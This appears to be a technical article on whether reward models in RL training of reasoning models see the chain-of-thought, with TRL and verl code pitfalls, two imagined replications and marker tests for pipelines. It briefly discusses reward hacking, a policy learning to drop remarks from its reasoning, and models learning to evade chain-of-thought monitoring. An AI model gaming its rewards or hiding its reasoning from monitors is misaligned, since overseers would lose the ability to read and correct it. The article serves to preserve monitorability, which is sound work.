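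No single pipeline-wide choice to keep or remove the thinking works for every reward in this table. If a parser removes the thinking before any scorer runs, the helpfulness score is right, but the harmlessness model loses most of its input and the language reward has no words to count. If the thinking stays in, the helpfulness model is also given text it shouldn't score.

DeepSeek-AI applied the language reward to both reasoning and non-reasoning data, so the reward also puts direct pressure on the model's thinking on helpfulness prompts. A replication that leaves it out puts less direct pressure on the thinking than the original did, even if it gives the helpfulness model the right text.

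The rule is easy to omit when describing the recipe. DeepSeek-AI's formulas label the input of both reward models "Response", and the distinction between the summary and the whole response appears only in the prose. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes the last stage as adding model-based preference rewards for helpfulness and safety, but that description doesn't specify which text each model scores. A team working from the formulas or the survey alone would probably send both models the same text.

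Length is another reason to follow the rule. DeepSeek-AI trained the helpfulness model on sequences of at most 8,192 tokens and set no explicit limit when using it. The policy's outputs in the first RL stage could reach 32,768 tokens, and the second stage kept most of the first stage's settings. A replication that scores helpfulness on whole responses could give its reward model inputs four times as long as any it had trained on. (The harmlessness model had the same training settings, so DeepSeek-AI may have accepted this risk there.)

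Replications can also differ in how many steps they train with preference rewards. DeepSeek-AI used these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. If the stage kept the earlier batch size of 512 outputs, those 400 steps covered at most 204,800 outputs, and only the outputs for general prompts had a preference score. A replication that used these rewards from the start would apply them for more than four times as many steps.

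If a team lists both reward models by name in TRL, Hugging Face's trainer code from April 2026 scores every prompt with both and adds the two scores together, whereas DeepSeek-AI used only one of the models for each prompt. To follow DeepSeek-AI's rule, the team has to wrap each reward model in a Python function, which can use an extra dataset column to tell which prompts it applies to, return `None` for the others, and cut the text where necessary. The missing scores do no harm here because every attempt at a question belongs to the same dataset and is therefore scored by the same model.

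verl's built-in route takes only one reward model. According to verl, a custom function can reach several through a single address, so it can choose a model by dataset name and cut the text where necessary.

The rule to score helpfulness "on the final summary" doesn't cover a rollout that reaches the token limit while thinking, because that rollout has no final summary. A team could give it a fixed low score, give the helpfulness model an empty answer, or leave the rollout out of the update. Each choice is compatible with the rule but trains the model differently.

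### Two imagined replications

Suppose two teams train the same Qwen3 model with GRPO on the same prompts. Each prompt is a list of messages with one user turn. Both teams intend to follow DeepSeek-AI's recipe. Each writes a short reward function that picks the reward model for the prompt's dataset, formats the conversation with that model's chat template, and returns the score. Neither function has any code to handle the thinking text.

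| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | verl, February 2026 | TRL, April 2026, with Transformers 5 |
| Tools | None | A calculator, rarely called |
| Reward models built on | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 |
| What the function receives | One string with thinking, tags and answer | A message with the thinking in its own field |
| What the template writes | Thinking and answer | Answer |
| Helpfulness model reads | Thinking and answer | Answer |
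| Harmlessness model reads | Thinking and answer | Answer |
| Half of the rule it follows | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |

Qwen3's template keeps the thinking in Team A's input because the message comes after the last user query. Team B's calculator causes TRL to attach a response schema, which probably moves the thinking into a field that Llama 3.1's template ignores.

Both teams could write that they "scored helpfulness and harmlessness with reward models, following DeepSeek-R1", but each would have followed it for only one of the two rewards. If two rollouts refuse a request for a dangerous recipe but one of them works out the recipe while thinking, only Team A's harmlessness model can penalize that rollout for it. If a rollout's thinking calls the user's question silly before giving a polite answer, Team A's helpfulness model may lower the score and so train the policy to leave such remarks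 out. DeepSeek-AI wanted to avoid this kind of interference.

It would be hard to guess which difference is responsible. In the next table, only Team B's configuration changes.

| Change to Team B's configuration | What its reward models read |
|---|---|
| None | Answer |
| Reward models built on Qwen3 | Thinking and answer, if the field is named `reasoning_content` |
| No tools, original tokenizer | Thinking and answer |
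| No tools, tokenizer saved from an earlier run with tools | Answer |
| The same, with Transformers 4 | Thinking and answer |

The thinking disappears only when a parser has moved it to a new field and the reward model's template ignores that field. If Team A switched to TRL and then tried only the calculator or only a Llama-based reward model, its scorers would still receive the thinking. Testing the changes one at a time would therefore suggest that both were safe, even though making both removes the thinking. The last two rows differ only in the version of one library, which many teams upgrade without much thought.

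The usual training plots wouldn't show much about whether the reward function saw the reasoning. Scores from different reward models have different scales, so a gap between the teams' reward curves means nothing. TRL's table of completions includes the thinking whether or not the reward function received it. TRL also logs `frac_reward_zero_std`, the share of rollouts in groups where every reward was the same. If the scorer is a judge with a few fixed grades, this number might give a hint, because it should be higher when a consistent judge reads only short, similar answers. But it also depends on how hard the questions are.

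All of this follows from code and documentation. No published study appears to compare two replications that differ only in whether the scorer reads the thinking, so we don't know how much the two trained models would differ. The closest measurement comes from OpenAI. After graders accidentally read reasoning during training for GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training and found that the accident had no effect on a general monitorability score. That is somewhat reassuring for Team A, but the accident affected only part of OpenAI's training, while Team A's helpfulness model reads the thinking in every rollout it scores.

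A simple, direct experiment would be to continue training one checkpoint twice with the same reward model, stripping the thinking from the scorer's input in only one of the runs. Each setup would need several random seeds, because RL runs with identical settings also diverge. A team could compare the results using the datasets and reference code that OpenAI has released for measuring chain-of-thought monitorability, although some of those evaluations rely on private or restricted data.

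### What open recipes disclose

Published recipes usually name the scorer but less consistently specify its input. Open-R1, Hugging Face's public attempt to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, released its training scripts and configuration files in 2025. Its GRPO configurations relied on rule-based rewards such as correctness and format, so the project did not have to decide what text a helpfulness model should receive. Readers can determine which text the correctness function searched only by reading the code.

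The relevant code for OLMo 3, Ai2's open model family, is Open Instruct. In 2025, it passed its judge the answer from well-formed rollouts and the unfinished thinking from truncated ones. A reader therefore needs both the exact revision of the repository and the judge's prompt to know what the judge received in a given run.

NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 with NeMo RL and NeMo Gym. The judge's prompt and the reward code would not be enough to show whether the model server removed the thinking before scoring. NVIDIA's software-engineering recipe for Qwen3-30B, however, names the reasoning parser, supplies the custom chat template and explains how it calculates both rewards, which is enough to establish that neither reward uses the thinking.

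Papers about reasoning, such as the 2026 studies by Yan and Hewitt and by Zhu and colleagues, tend to be more explicit about what the scorer receives, because that input is part of the experiment.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that cover only RL training and that it expects to revise. One is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The purpose is to stop models from learning to evade chain-of-thought monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

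This rule conflicts with half of DeepSeek-AI's, because a harmlessness model that reads the whole response is an automated grader with access to the reasoning. The disagreement may depend on who can read the reasoning. Anyone who runs DeepSeek-R1 can read all of its reasoning, whereas a developer that hides the raw reasoning from users can leave it unscored and keep it for monitoring. An open-model team that wants its model's reasoning to be both harmless and useful for monitoring will have to compromise, perhaps by filtering harmful reasoning when the model is in use rather than training against it.

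OpenAI's rule also needs some interpretation, because length penalties and DeepSeek-AI's language reward change what the policy writes while thinking, even though neither involves a model grading text.

Controlling what graders can read doesn't stop rewards on the answer from affecting the reasoning, so it makes sense to measure the reasoning as well. OpenAI states in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

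### How to check a pipeline

OpenAI's graders had access to reasoning in several training runs before the company found out, so intending to keep reasoning from graders isn't enough. The most dependable check is to save the exact text each scorer receives, as late in the pipeline as possible.

In TRL, a custom reward function can log the text it scores by calling `log_extra` with a column name and one value per rollout. A reward model listed by name can't do this, because the trainer builds its input inside the `_calculate_rewards` method. A team can add a line there to save the variable `texts`, or wrap the model in a custom reward function. In verl's documented examples, a team would save `grm_prompt` for a judge or `disrm_prompt` for a reward model just before the code sends the request. The judge's server then applies the judge's chat template. The template shouldn't change the wording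 of a single user message, but a length limit on the server could cut the message short.

Reading a few saved inputs is worthwhile, but whole responses can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so a missing passage is easy to overlook. The team can automate the check by inserting three invented words as markers into the token IDs of a real rollout, one near the start of the thinking, one near its end and one in the answer. A real rollout is better than a handwritten one because it has the model's actual tags and lacks the opening tag if the prompt supplies it.

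The team then runs this rollout through the unmodified scoring code and searches the saved input for the three words.

| Start of thinking | End of thinking | Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Found | Found | Whole-response scoring |
| Missing | Missing | Found | Answer-only scoring |
| Missing | Found | Found | The scorer keeps only the end of the text |
| Found | Missing | Missing | A length limit cut the text |
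| Missing | Missing | Missing | The scorer received an empty string or the wrong message |

In TRL, a convenient way to insert the prepared rollout is to override `_generate_single_turn`, the method that returns the sampled token IDs, in a test version of the trainer. The override returns the marked IDs, and decoding, parsing and scoring then run as they would in training. TRL also has an official option for supplying outputs, `rollout_func`, but in the April 2026 code it appears to fail when tools are on, because the tool loop uses variables that only the normal generation path sets. In verl, a team can pass the prepared rollout to the reward worker's `compute_score` method, which uses either a custom function or the built-in reward model.

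One finished rollout isn't a sufficient test. The same markers should go into at least these cases:

- a rollout that stops in the middle of its thinking
- a rollout with two closing think tags, or with none
- a rollout with a malformed tool call
- a tool call, its result, more thinking and an answer
- a conversation with a second user message, if training includes any

When a rollout has several passages of thinking, each needs its own marker, since a template may keep one passage and delete another. The team should write down the expected result for each case before running the test. Under DeepSeek-AI's rule, for example, the helpfulness model should never receive a marker from the thinking, even when the rollout has no answer, and the harmlessness model should receive every marker.

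A variant of this test can run throughout training. A custom reward function in TRL receives each rollout's token IDs, so it can decode a short passage from the middle of the thinking and look for it in the text it is about to score. It can then log the share of scored texts that contain the passage through another callback, `log_metric`, which records one number per batch. TRL averages these numbers over each logging step. The share should stay at 0 for answer-only scoring or at 1 for whole-response scoring. A value of 0.1 would mean that the scored text includes the thinking in about a tenth of the rollouts, perhaps because the parser fails on them. The function should leave out rollouts without thinking and choose a passage that the answer doesn't repeat.

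These tests establish whether the thinking reaches the scorer, but not how much it changes the score. To find that out, the team takes a set of answers, gives each one two different passages of thinking, and scores both versions. It also scores some identical inputs twice, because a judge that samples its replies will disagree with itself. The part of the variance that comes from the thinking is then:

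    thinking variance = ½ × mean of (score with thinking 1 − score with thinking 2)²
                      − ½ × mean of (first score − repeat score of the same input)²

Suppose the mean squared difference is 0.020 for the pairs and 0.008 for the repeats. Halving these gives variances of 0.010 and 0.004, so the thinking variance is 0.006, a standard deviation of about 0.08. If rewards within a group normally have a standard deviation of 0.2, or a variance of 0.04, the thinking accounts for about 15% of that variance. In groups where the answers are equally good, the thinking's share will be much larger, and GRPO will scale up its effect.

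If the scorer reads only the answer, the estimate should be close to zero, but it may not be exactly zero because a reward model can give the same text slightly different scores in different batches. Before dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores, TRL adds 0.0001 to it and verl adds 0.000001, so verl amplifies these rounding errors more. If the scores in a group differ only by rounding, with a standard deviation of 0.00001, a rollout one standard deviation above the mean gets an advantage of about 0.09 in TRL and 0.91 in verl. The errors have no consistent direction, so they mostly add noise, but they mean that a large advantage in verl isn't proof that the scorer read the thinking.

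A team should repeat the marker test whenever it changes the framework, the Transformers version, the tokenizer, either chat template, the server's launch command or the set of tools. The test needs only a few prepared rollouts, so it can run automatically before each job and stop the job if a result changes.

### What a report should state

A reader can reconstruct the scorer's input only if the report covers every step that can alter it. For a reasoning model trained with RL, that means:

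- for each scorer, which parts of the rollout it read: thinking, answer, tool results and earlier turns
- what happened to rollouts that were truncated, malformed or impossible to score
- the revision of the training framework, and the versions of Transformers and the inference server
- the chat templates of the policy and of each reward model, as files, with the options used
- any response schema or reasoning parser, and the names of the fields it produced
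- any other reward based on the thinking, such as length, repetition or language
- whether the weight update masked the thinking tokens
- for how many steps, and on what share of the prompts, each scorer was active

The team should also print one complete scorer input for a finished rollout and one for a truncated rollout. One example of each can't rule out occasional parsing failures, but readers could tell without running the code whether the scorer receives the reasoning. In the imagined case, two such printouts would have shown Team A and Team B that they had built different rewards.
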